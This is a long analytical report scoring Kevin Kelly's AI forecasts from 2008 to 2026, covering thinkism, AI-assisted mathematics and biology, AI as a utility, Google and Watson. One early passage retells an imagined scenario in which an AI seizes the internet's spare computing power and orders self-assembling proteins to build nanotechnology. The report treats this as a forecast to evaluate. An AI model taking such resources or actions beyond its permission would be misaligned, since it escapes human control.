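# Kevin Kelly's AI forecasts since 2008: how they developed and how they scored

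## Kevin Kelly, his AI writings and how to score them

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American writer and editor who published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) years before neural networks became the standard way to build it. According to Kelly's own *Biography*, he left college after a year and never took a degree. He edited the Whole Earth Review, a small journal of unorthodox ideas, before helping to launch the technology magazine Wired in 1993. He was Wired's executive editor for its first seven years. He was also a founding board member of the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking and is building a clock to run for 10,000 years. In 2005 he started The Technium, a blog about the nature of technology, where he has published much of his writing on AI.

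Kelly's writing on AI has reached readers well outside the technology press. The columnist David Brooks discussed Kelly's October 2014 Wired article on AI in *Our machine masters*, which Business Standard also carried. Kelly's 2016 book, *The Inevitable*, made the New York Times and Wall Street Journal bestseller lists, and Long Now described his 2017 essay on superhuman AI as "widely-shared". The business site StartupNation ran an excerpt from the book, *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016), with praise from the reviewer David Pogue: "What makes Kevin Kelly different is that he's right." Enough time has now passed to test that claim against Kelly's AI forecasts.

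### The singularity and Kurzweil's dates

Kelly wrote much of this work in response to other people's forecasts, above all the forecast of a singularity, a point at which self-improving AI makes technical progress so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to spread the idea. The argument is that people will build an AI somewhat smarter than themselves. Because it will be better than they are at building AI, it will build a smarter one. The process will then repeat, with each version solving other scientific problems faster than the last.

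Kurzweil's publisher credits his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with the forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Kurzweil expected the singularity to follow by 2045, though the first event could happen without the second. Kelly's objections in 2008 were almost entirely to the second. In *Thinkism*, a post on The Technium, he granted that a smarter-than-human AI might well emerge "on or long before 2045" but denied that much would happen the next day.

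Kelly had a specific picture of the singularity in mind. He quoted an essay called *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which describes an imagined AI that takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how to design artificial proteins. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building advanced nanotechnology. Kurzweil's 2005 book described the singularity differently, as a merging of human bodies and minds with technology, which could in principle happen gradually. Kelly used the word to mean runaway self-improvement, and it has that meaning in the rest of this report.

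Nine years later, Kurzweil still held to his first date, 2029. For the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, not explosively. He said each added level takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity, but the field was making exponential progress on both, so the levels would arrive at a steady pace. He thought AI was not many levels short of what the human neocortex can do, and that 2029 still looked "comfortable". As of December 2026, neither of his dates has come.

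### The main texts

*Thinkism*, timestamped 29 September 2008 on The Technium, is the earliest relevant text. Kelly uses the word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem without experiments and work in the world. The page also has a timestamp for an edit on 21 November 2025, so the wording available to score may not be the original. But Kelly reused the central passage, on cancer, ageing and nuclear fusion, almost word for word in the 2017 essay, so at least that passage predates the edit.

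Kelly's *A New Kind of Mind* appeared four months after *Thinkism*. It was his answer to the yearly question that the website Edge puts to scientists and writers. The question for 2009 was what will change everything, and his answer was cheap AI. Kelly's *Articles*, a list of his published pieces, dates the Wired article to 27 October 2014 and the essay on superhuman AI, which first ran in the online magazine Backchannel, to 25 April 2017. The 2014 forecasts are a little older than their publication date, because Kelly explained in *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, a note on The Technium, that he had handed in the piece that spring and that Wired had cut it in half. Another of his Edge answers, *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), contains an earlier version of part of the 2017 argument.

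His list includes a Wired article on AI-made art, a form of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), dated 17 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later. The next large batch is recent and comes from his blog, The Technium. *Three Modes of Cognition* describes the state of AI in February 2026 and refers to an earlier post, *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, which also treats intelligence as a compound of simpler elements. Kelly dated a draft set of questions and answers for robots 13 April 2026. The blog lists its newest posts first, so the essays above that draft, including *Why Are LLMs Smart?* and *Robot Basketball*, are later. An LLM, or large language model, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are based on LLMs.

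| Date | Text | What Kelly claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2008 | *Thinkism* | Intelligence alone cannot solve problems, so smarter-than-human AI will not bring an instant singularity |
| January 2009 | *A New Kind of Mind* | Cheap AI everywhere would disrupt life hundreds of times more than electricity did |
| 27 October 2014 | *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* | AI will spread through everyday products, and for ten years nearly all of it will be narrow specialists |
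| 2015 | *Call Them Artificial Aliens* | What matters most about thinking machines is that they will think differently from people |
| 2016 | *The Inevitable* | People will "cognify" things, adding AI to existing products and processes as they once added electricity to tools |
| 25 April 2017 | *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* | The expected takeover by superhuman AI is a myth, built on five assumptions without evidence |
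| 17 November 2022 | *What AI-Generated Art Really Means for Human Creativity* | AI-made art has a bearing on human creativity |
| February 2026 | *Three Modes of Cognition* | LLMs far exceed people in book knowledge but lack a firm grasp of the physical world and do not learn on the job |
| 2026, after 13 April | *Our Uncertain Uncertainties* | In one possible future, nobody will know even in 2029 whether human-level general AI can be built |
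| 2026, after 13 April | *Why Are LLMs Smart?* | Making neural networks ever larger will bring diminishing returns |
| 2026, after 13 April | *Robot Basketball* | Robots will not beat the best human professionals by 2040 |
| 2026, after 13 April | *Most Improbable Agent of You* | Within about a decade, one person could afford to train a model as capable as today's best |
| 2026, after 13 April | *Swarm Intelligence* | In fifty years, AI is more likely to be a mass of small, unseen systems than one giant one |

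Most of these claims have no deadline, or a loose one. Kelly's biography describes *The Inevitable* in one place as a book about the next 20 years and in another as a book about the next 30, so the deadline for its forecasts is either 2036 or 2046. The only deadline in the table that has passed is the ten-year one from the 2014 article.

Kelly never doubted that AI would be useful, though that column might suggest he did. In *Thinkism* he had "no doubt" that a very capable AI could speed up science. In his 2009 Edge answer he expected people to use AI to cure cancer and also to waste it on silly things, as they had with earlier kinds of power. The AI he described there was a mind that "learns and improves itself", so self-improvement as such did not trouble him either. The 2017 essay treats the strangeness of machine thinking as its chief benefit. In *Robot Basketball*, while betting against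 the robots, he called himself "incredibly optimistic about AIs" and predicted that AIs would do a lot of knowledge work and accelerate most scientific fields.

That optimism allows for serious problems. In *Protopia*, a 2026 essay named after his word for a future that gets slightly better each year, he predicted that AI would cause "the greatest problems we have ever had". He also wrote that the world can improve without a singularity.

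In 2008 Kelly was skeptical of a sudden takeoff, in which a smarter-than-human AI would transform the world within days or months. In 2017 he was skeptical of a takeover, in which such an AI would seize people's jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. Impressive progress in AI therefore counts against him only where it came faster, or reached further, than he allowed.

### Rules for scoring

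Kelly has worked on this problem himself. In 2001 he and Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, started Long Bets, which Kelly's biography describes as "a mechanism to make predictions socially responsible". In *Robot Basketball*, the writer Craig Mod bet that robots could beat the best human players in a full regulation game by 2040, and Kelly bet that they could not. The winner has to buy a round of gelato. The robots must field a full team, be no bigger than professional players, and follow the standard rules on substitutions and length of play. These terms are unusually precise for a forecast and should leave little to dispute in 2040.

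Almost nothing else Kelly has written about AI is that exact, because essays aren't bets. The fair way to handle them is to judge each claim as he worded it and by the date he gave, and to resist improving it with hindsight in either direction. Five verdicts cover the cases:

- Held up: by the claim's own date, or by December 2026 if it has none, events match the words.
- Partly held up: some of the claim came true and some did not, or the direction was right and the size was wrong.
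- Failed: the date passed without the event, or events contradict the claim.
- Not yet due: the date lies after December 2026, or the claim depends on something that has not happened.
- Too vague to score: no evidence that anyone could collect would settle it.

If Kelly wrote that something will happen but gave no date, events can prove him right, but waiting can't prove him wrong. If he wrote that something will never happen, events can only prove him wrong, so "held up" means "held up so far". Some sentences look like forecasts but describe the evidence at the time. Early in the 2017 essay, Kelly conceded that the assumptions he was attacking "might be true in the future", but objected that nothing yet supported them. That objection has to be checked against what people knew in April 2017. Whether the assumptions have come true since is a separate and more interesting question. *Our Uncertain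 Uncertainties* gets no verdict because Kelly wrote that he was not predicting the future it describes.

The central claim of *Thinkism* is a conditional forecast. Kelly supposed that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody can score that until such an AI exists, and people will disagree about whether one does. The forecast at the end of the post is too vague to score at all. Kelly predicted that the singularity would keep retreating and never arrive, but also that people would one day look back and decide it had already happened, so he would be right whether it never came or everyone agreed that it had.

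We also have to score a forecast's outcome separately from the reasoning behind it. In 2008 Kelly bet that the first smarter-than-human intelligence would come from Google rather than from Apple, IBM or "two unknown guys in a garage", because he thought it would emerge from the web, as a kind of world-wide computer. If a Google laboratory gets there first by training a model in its own data centres, he will have named the right company but been wrong about how it would happen. Giving him full marks for that would give readers too much reason to trust his way of thinking about AI on the next question.

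The scoring rules apply more fully to some of Kelly's forecasts than to others. In the 2014 article, as quoted in History of Information's entry on it, Kelly predicted that over the next ten years 99 percent of the AI people dealt with, directly or indirectly, would be specialist software, the kind that can translate any language but do little else. That period ended in October 2024, so anyone can check whether the AI systems people were using by then each did one job or many. The count is open to dispute because "indirectly" includes every spam filter and film recommendation, and nobody keeps a tally of such encounters, but more evidence would help resolve it.

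The 2017 essay's statement that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept" can't be checked against test results in the same way. If an AI beat people on a hundred different tests, Kelly could reply that each test measures one kind of thinking and that no sum of them amounts to being smarter. The statement is about how to use a word, so it has to be assessed by the argument behind it. One point against it is that Kelly had used "smarter-than-human AI" in 2008 without any sign of finding it meaningless. But the same essay also claims that AIs will surpass people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better", and a single system that did so would refute that claim.

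## The claim that intelligence alone cannot solve problems

In *Thinkism*, Kelly accepted that people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, but he rejected the idea that it would then quickly solve everything else. He called that idea "a confusion between intelligence and work".

Kelly argued that curing cancer or stopping ageing requires finding out how cells age and go wrong. Even a very clever reader couldn't learn this from the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the answer. The missing facts have to come from experiments, which can't run faster than the processes in the living cells being studied, and trials on people take longer. An AI that thought instantly would still have to wait for results, so "not much" would happen the day after it appeared. In physics the delay comes from equipment, and Kelly wrote that even physicists a thousand times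 smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly argued in 2008 that simulation does not remove the need for real experiments, because people can speed up a simulated cell but still have to test it against real cells, at the pace of real cells. The fifth point of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), which reuses most of the 2008 argument, adds that a simulation runs faster than the thing it simulates only because it leaves something out, and that one with every detail put back would run slower than the real thing. Kelly did think simplified simulations were useful for picking out promising paths. The 2017 essay also applies the argument to intelligence itself, saying that inventing a smarter kind of mind would take data, trial and error as well as thought.

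Kelly claims that problems like ageing need many rounds of experiment, and that nobody can do much to shorten the laboratory time in each round. If a discovery needs *n* rounds, each with thinking time *h* and laboratory time *t*, the total time is *n* × (*h* + *t*). A fast enough AI can bring *h* close to zero, but the total can't fall below *n* × *t*. If thinking used to take up half of each round, infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of research.

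Put this way, the flaw in the scenario Kelly mocked is that *n* is 1, not that the AI ignores the physical world. The AI orders proteins and waits for them to arrive, but it is hard to believe that proteins nobody has ever made would fit together into a working machine at the first attempt. Kelly did have grounds for the word "thinkism", because the same essay suggests that even humans could probably solve the difficulties by thinking about them for a few centuries. Hardly anyone disputes that science involves experiments, but it is unclear how many a much better thinker would need.

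### The reply of 2013

*Think Twice* (2013), the fullest answer to Kelly, argued that a superior intelligence could manage with fewer experiments and run them faster. The long blog post was apparently by the futurist writer Michael Anissimov.

Part of the case is that people often fail to use what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Polished lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to show cells arrived only in the 17th century. Today's journals and databases may likewise contain the pieces of discoveries that nobody has put together.

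The post's most striking example is a portrait of Napoleon reduced to 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information, which half the people in one study recognised. I think this supports Kelly more than it supports the post's claim that a good mind needs little data. People recognise the blurred Napoleon because they have seen sharper pictures of him, so they only need the 168 bits to pick him out from faces they already know. No arrangement of 42 pixels would show them what a stranger looked like. Existing data are very useful when the answer resembles something already measured, but Kelly's examples were mostly things nobody had measured yet.

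*Think Twice* is stronger on experiments. It lists four ways to speed them up: run each one faster, get more out of it, run many at once, and choose better ones. Running many at once was already routine. The post describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might choose experiments well enough to learn from ten what a lesser one learns from a thousand. Finally, it questions Kelly's target, because doctors might extend life by repairing damage faster than it builds up, without fully understanding how cells age.

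The post then overstates its case. It notes that computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire, and calls it absurd that such a speed-up would make little difference to science. But the speed-up applies to *h* and leaves *t* unchanged. The post also accepts that physical experiments will be needed to verify an AI's models, which is most of Kelly's point.

The discussion of *Think Twice* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, exposed weaknesses in both sides' arguments. One commenter argued that a machine could combine far more existing data than people can, without any new experiments. The post's author liked the idea but asked for examples of breakthroughs made this way. Another commenter pointed out that as everything else speeds up, the slowest parts hold progress back, and gave particle accelerators as the best example. In 2013 there was little evidence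 to settle any of this. There is much more now, and it varies greatly between fields, depending on how each checks its results.

### Mathematics, where thinking is enough

Kelly's examples were cancer, ageing, fusion and particle physics. He left out mathematics, where an argument can be checked without a laboratory.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, all lie on a single line. The position of those zeros governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

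Volunteers checked the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

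This was the most famous mathematical result of that half-year. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI's models settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, had given only a 10 percent chance that another of the million-dollar Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year. *Think Twice* was right that surprise is one of the hallmarks of great intelligence.

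Kelly wrote that without experiments, prototypes and failures an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". That is false for mathematics. He could answer that he meant only practical problems, and the rest of the passage supports that reading, but the sentence itself has no such limit.

The proof was not instant, though. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reports that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The computer checks don't explain the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. But none of this waiting is the kind Kelly described, which is limited by the speed of natural processes.

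Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent commentator on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should carry over beyond mathematics to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Williams allows that the ability may not extend far past abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

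The answer matters for the 2017 version of Kelly's argument because an experiment on an AI is itself a computation. He is right that researchers have to run such experiments, and in his 2026 post *Without a theory of intelligence* he still says that understanding intelligence will require building things. But the wait for results depends on how many chips a laboratory can get and how long a training run lasts. A laboratory can shorten that wait by buying more chips, whereas medical researchers can't make cells age faster by spending more. So the argument is much weaker as a limit on AI self-improvement, which a singularity depends on most, than as a limit on medicine.

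### Proteins and the value of old data

Protein folding falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In the scenario Kelly mocked, an AI solved the whole problem in hours.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins with close to laboratory accuracy in a contest where only the organisers had the measured shapes. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines such clues with patterns it learned from known structures to predict each atom's position.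 A prediction usually takes minutes or hours. By 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predictions, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold offers support for both Kelly and *Think Twice*. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. Without that half-century of slow work, AlphaFold would have had nothing to learn from, which fits Kelly's argument. But the archive also contained enough information to produce a general method that no human had managed to extract from it, and this supports *Think Twice*. Kelly's picture of an AI that only reads and thinks made this kind of discovery sound less likely than it was.

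The AI in the scenario also designs proteins that don't exist in nature, which is harder than AlphaFold's original task. Progress in protein design gives the best measure of how much better thinking can improve the choice of experiments. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, an AI system for this task. About 19 percent of the proteins it designed to stick to chosen targets worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of the laboratory's earlier method. Testing fewer than a hundred designs per target was enough to find ones that worked. BindCraft, published in 2025, had success rates between 10 and 100 percent, depending on the target.

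That is close to the ratio in *Think Twice*, which has ten experiments in place of a thousand. Still, somebody has to make and test each batch, and sticking to a target is far simpler for a protein than assembling into a machine. I think the 2008 scenario was right about the direction of protein science but wrong about it taking hours, and it left out decades of measurement.

### A drug, and an enzyme without a known job

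Kelly's argument holds up best in medicine. One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and makes it steadily harder to breathe. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug should block and to design the molecule. It went from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, finishing around the start of 2021. That stage often takes several years.

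Progress then slowed. The company had to test the drug in animals, then for safety in healthy volunteers, and did not begin a trial in patients until 2023. The trial treated 71 people in China for 12 weeks, and Nature Medicine published the results in June 2025. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by 20 among the 17 on a placebo. This is promising, but the groups were tiny and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. The drug still needed larger and longer trials before any regulator was likely to approve it.

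After 18 months of AI-assisted design, it took more than four years of testing to reach even an early result. If the design had taken no time at all, the result would have come a year and a half sooner. Testing more patients in parallel doesn't help much either. With 7,000 patients instead of 71, the result would have been far more certain, but the treatment would still have taken 12 weeks. Better design could also help by sending fewer bad drugs into trials, but we can't tell from one drug whether it does.

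The best answer so far to the LessWrong request for a breakthrough found in existing data came in September 2026. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. A database search can show that a set of genes exists and looks interesting, but biologists generally have to put the genes into cells or test tubes to learn what they do. Under Kelly's distinction between thinking and work, the search counts as thinking and the experiments count as work.

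Credit for the discovery is also in dispute. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21 hours don't include some of the human thinking that went into the search, and the case is weaker evidence of what AI can find alone.

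### Robots and the basketball bet

Kelly has recently extended the argument from cells to machines. In *Three Modes of Cognition* he wrote that AI lacks a "flawless grasp of the real world", and that this was why there were so few robots. Flawlessness is a very high standard, since people don't have such a grasp either. His own examples also fit his claim poorly, because he counts knowing how proteins fold as part of this sense of the world, and says the same sense already lets Waymo's robot taxis drive better than people.

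Kelly's bet with Craig Mod, in *Robot Basketball*, is a cleaner test of the claim. Kelly expects AI to speed up robotics, so they disagree about how much intelligence can shorten work that also requires a lot of physical trial and error. His reasons for doubting that robots will beat the best professionals by 2040 are nearly all physical. He estimates that a person uses about 400 watts playing basketball and that a machine needs about 2,000 for the same effort, and engineers have already spent more than a century improving motors. Robots also break when they fall, and small faults disable them. Building a machine that does everything a player does is much harder than building one that only shoots or only sprints.

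The energy problem looks like the weakest of these. At 2,000 watts, 48 minutes of play would use 1.6 kilowatt-hours. Good lithium-ion cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so a full game would require between 6 and 7 kilograms of cells. Even if the onboard computers doubled the power needed, a robot the size of a professional player could probably carry the batteries. The rules of the bet also allow teams to substitute players.

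Robots' record so far fits Kelly's view that coping with falls and combining skills are harder problems. Toyota's basketball robot CUE6 made a shot from 24.55 metres in 2024, a record for a humanoid robot, but it does not play the game. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025, robots ran races and played football, but often fell over and needed people to help them up. Kelly wrote in 2026 of "fast advancements" in sprinting, kicking and shooting, and conceded that robots might beat a decent high school team by 2040. The bet is not yet due, and I'd still rather have Kelly's side of it. But 14 years is a long time at the present pace, and better AI could help most with the skill he thinks hardest, combining all the others.

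### What can be scored before a superhuman AI exists

Kelly's general claim that intelligence alone can't solve problems has held up in medicine but not in mathematics. In protein science he was right that the data had to come first, but he underestimated how much an AI could get out of them. His prediction that AI would speed up science has held up, even though the systems doing it fall short of the "super AI" he had in mind. He also grew surer of that prediction, writing in 2008 that discovery would "hopefully" accelerate and in 2017 that it "certainly" would.

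Kelly's forecast about the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears can't be scored until such an AI exists. But he worded it more broadly than "not much" suggests. In both essays he says there will be no instant discoveries in the "minute, hour, day or year" that it appears. That still looks likely to hold for a cure for ageing, but it looks doubtful for discoveries in general. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once, produced by models that few people would call smarter than humans at everything. An AI that was smarter at everything would presumably do at least as well in its first year.

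Kelly has since told the historian Nils Gilman on a podcast that "we are already in the Singularity", as quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. That seems to make the question moot. The blog uses "Singularity" there to mean the merging of people and machines, so the remark isn't a retraction of what he wrote in 2008 about a sudden takeoff. It resembles the ending of *Thinkism*, in which people recognise the singularity only by looking back.

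## The forecast of cheap AI built into everything

Kelly's earliest forecast about the spread of cheap AI, his 2009 comparison with electricity, is too vague to score because disruption has no standard measure. His October 2014 Wired article is more precise and gives dates, numbers and company names. Two years later, he expanded it into the chapter "Cognifying" in *The Inevitable*.

### Why AI revived when it did

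AI had disappointed its backers for much of the previous 60 years. Kelly credited its recovery to cheap parallel chips, large collections of data and better algorithms.

A neural network consists of many simple units, each doing a little arithmetic on numbers from other units. An ordinary processor does most of these calculations one after another, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally meant for video games, does thousands at once. Kelly dated the use of GPUs for neural networks to 2009, when Andrew Ng's team at Stanford realised that the chips could run them. A cluster of GPUs took a day to do the calculations for a network with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned), which had taken traditional processors several weeks.

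Data mattered because a network learns by adjusting its parameters until it makes fewer mistakes on known examples. With too few examples, it can memorise them and then fail on anything new. By 2014 the internet held more examples than any laboratory could have produced, including search histories and the whole of Wikipedia.

Kelly described the algorithms as networks of stacked layers. When such a network recognises a face, one layer picks out an eye, the next pairs two eyes, and a later one adds a nose. He singled out a 2006 advance by Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, who found a way to train such a stack one layer at a time. The emphasis on this method is the weakest part of Kelly's account, because researchers had largely dropped it within about six years. With enough data and GPUs, they could train the whole stack at once using a technique from the 1980s.

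Chips and data also explain much about LLMs, which came later. Kelly could not have included the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before, which wasted much of a GPU's power. During training, a transformer takes in a whole passage at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give the others. The training also needs no human labels, because the network predicts the next word and the text already contains the answer.

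Kelly's account also left out how much size would matter. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The gain is small, but it held across many orders of magnitude, and the larger models also picked up skills such as arithmetic and programming. Kimi K3, a Chinese model described in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, 28,000 times as many as the network in Kelly's example. Kelly conceded on The Technium in 2026 that neural networks had mainly lacked scale. His 2016 forecast, that AI would keep improving as long as the three trends continued, has held up.

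### AI as a utility

Kelly compared AI to electricity and to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet. He predicted that companies would buy "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness" and put it behind their own products, and that customers could have as much intelligence as they wanted. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2014) agreed and placed himself and Kelly in the "AI-as-a-tool camp".

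This has held up almost exactly as a description of how companies sell AI. They charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Willison tested the model at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, so customers can buy as much intelligence as the job needs.

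Kelly also expected AI to be boring and almost invisible, like other utilities. That part of the forecast failed, because huge numbers of people now talk to chatbots by name. He expected AI to enliven "inert objects" too, but most of them are still inert. In August 2026 he looked back at the Internet of Things, the plan to put a connected chip in every toaster and shoe, and wrote, "This did not happen, as plausible as it sounds." He now expects smart glasses to do much of what the chips were meant to do, by scanning objects that have no chip.

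Kelly was right that AI would become cheap. In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five to ten times a year, and cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Generative AI has also reached nearly 53 percent of the population, faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

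The best-known line of the 2014 article says the business plans of the next 10,000 startups are easy to forecast: "Take X and add AI." An earlier edition of Stanford's index counted 1,812 newly funded AI companies worldwide in 2023, and at that rate 10,000 would take less than six years. But founders start far more than 10,000 companies a year, and most of those that opened in 2015 had nothing to do with AI. The forecast partly held up, since Kelly's formula fits the startups of 2024 much better than those founded right after the article.

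### Google and Watson

Kelly made one forecast in 2014 that named both a company and a year: "By 2024, Google's main product will not be search but AI." He recalled asking Google co-founder Larry Page at a party around 2002 why anyone would want to offer free web search when so many companies already did. Page told him that Google was really making an AI. Kelly concluded that Google was using search to improve its AI, rather than AI to improve its search, since every query and click helped to train the AI.

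The forecast failed when measured by revenue. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud revenue up 30% in Q4, Alphabet results mixed* puts search revenue at $54.03 billion for the last quarter of 2024. That is 56 percent of the $96.5 billion that Alphabet (2025), Google's parent company, reported for the quarter. Google Cloud, which rents out AI along with ordinary computing and storage, brought in $43.2 billion of the year's $350.0 billion, according to Webull's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Annual Report (Form 10-K)*. Even if all the cloud revenue had come from AI, it would have been only 12 percent of Alphabet's total for the year.

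In 2024 people still came to Google to search for things, and advertisers still paid to reach them, though Kelly's defenders could say that search had turned into AI by then. In 2014 a Google search mostly returned links. Ten years later Google often put an AI-written summary above them, and it also offered Gemini, a general chatbot. Steiner (2025) reported in Fortune that AI additions to search had led Alphabet's growth that quarter. But Kelly should have seen from his own comparison with electricity that adding AI to search wouldn't make AI the main product, because a washing-machine maker's main product is washing machines, not electricity. In *The Inevitable* he moved the date to 2026. That forecast isn't due until the end of the year, but at the end of 2024 search still earned four and a half times as much as the whole cloud business.

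Kelly's 2008 bet that Google would build the first smarter-than-human AI is not yet due. Google is a serious contender but has no clear lead. In March 2026 it ranked third in Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each. Stanford HAI gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Neither Apple nor IBM, which Kelly bet against, is near the top.

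IBM was nevertheless his leading example in 2014. He visited its laboratory to see Watson, the system that had beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. He expected it to become an outstanding medical diagnostician, but the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. Watson was also an odd example of Kelly's three causes, because the version that won the quiz combined many separate text-analysis methods and owed little to deep learning. Kelly was right that IBM would offer AI over the internet, but he was wrong to choose Watson as the system to watch.

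Kelly has a theory that would explain why his forecasts about prices were better than his forecasts about companies. In a TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, he compared technology to rain falling in a valley, where no one can predict the path of a single drop but the water will certainly run downhill. On that view, nobody should expect him to pick the winning company, but his forecasts about companies still count because he chose to make them.

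### How many companies, and what kind of AI

Kelly expected "an oligarchy of two or three" large AI companies because of a network effect, in which an AI with more users learns more from them, gets better, and so attracts still more users.

The Arena scores suggest a wider field. The leader is 22 points ahead of fourth place, which means that people would prefer its answer only about 53 times in 100. Even against DeepSeek, sixth with 1,424, the leader would win about 61 times. Money is more concentrated, and in August 2026 SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up* described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". Kelly's forecast partly held up, but so far the network effect hasn't been the main reason. OpenAI had few users when it began training LLMs on public text that any rival could also collect. The cost of computing is the greater obstacle for newcomers. The network effect may still matter,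 because Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies could pull ahead by training models directly on their users' feedback.

Kelly described those two or three AIs as "general-purpose", which fits poorly with the same article's 99 percent forecast about specialists. In his Business Standard column, David Brooks took up the forecast about specialists and told readers to expect "more modest machines" than HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kelly may well have been right if the measure is how often people encounter each kind of AI, since in October 2024 most internet users probably still encountered specialist AIs hundreds of times for every question they asked a chatbot.

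The forecast partly held up as a count, but it was a poor guide to which kind of AI would matter. The transformer's inventors first tested it on translation, Kelly's own example of a job for a specialist, and within a few years models built on the same design were writing essays and computer programs. Kelly still prefers specialist robots, and expects separate machines for cooking, cleaning and restocking shops.

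### Chess teams and jobs

Kelly expected people to work with AI more than compete against it, citing chess as evidence. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people could consult computers. Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament these human-machine teams, known as centaurs, won 53 games while programs playing alone won 42. He called a centaur the best chess player alive, and reasoned that AI could also help people become better pilots, doctors, judges and teachers.

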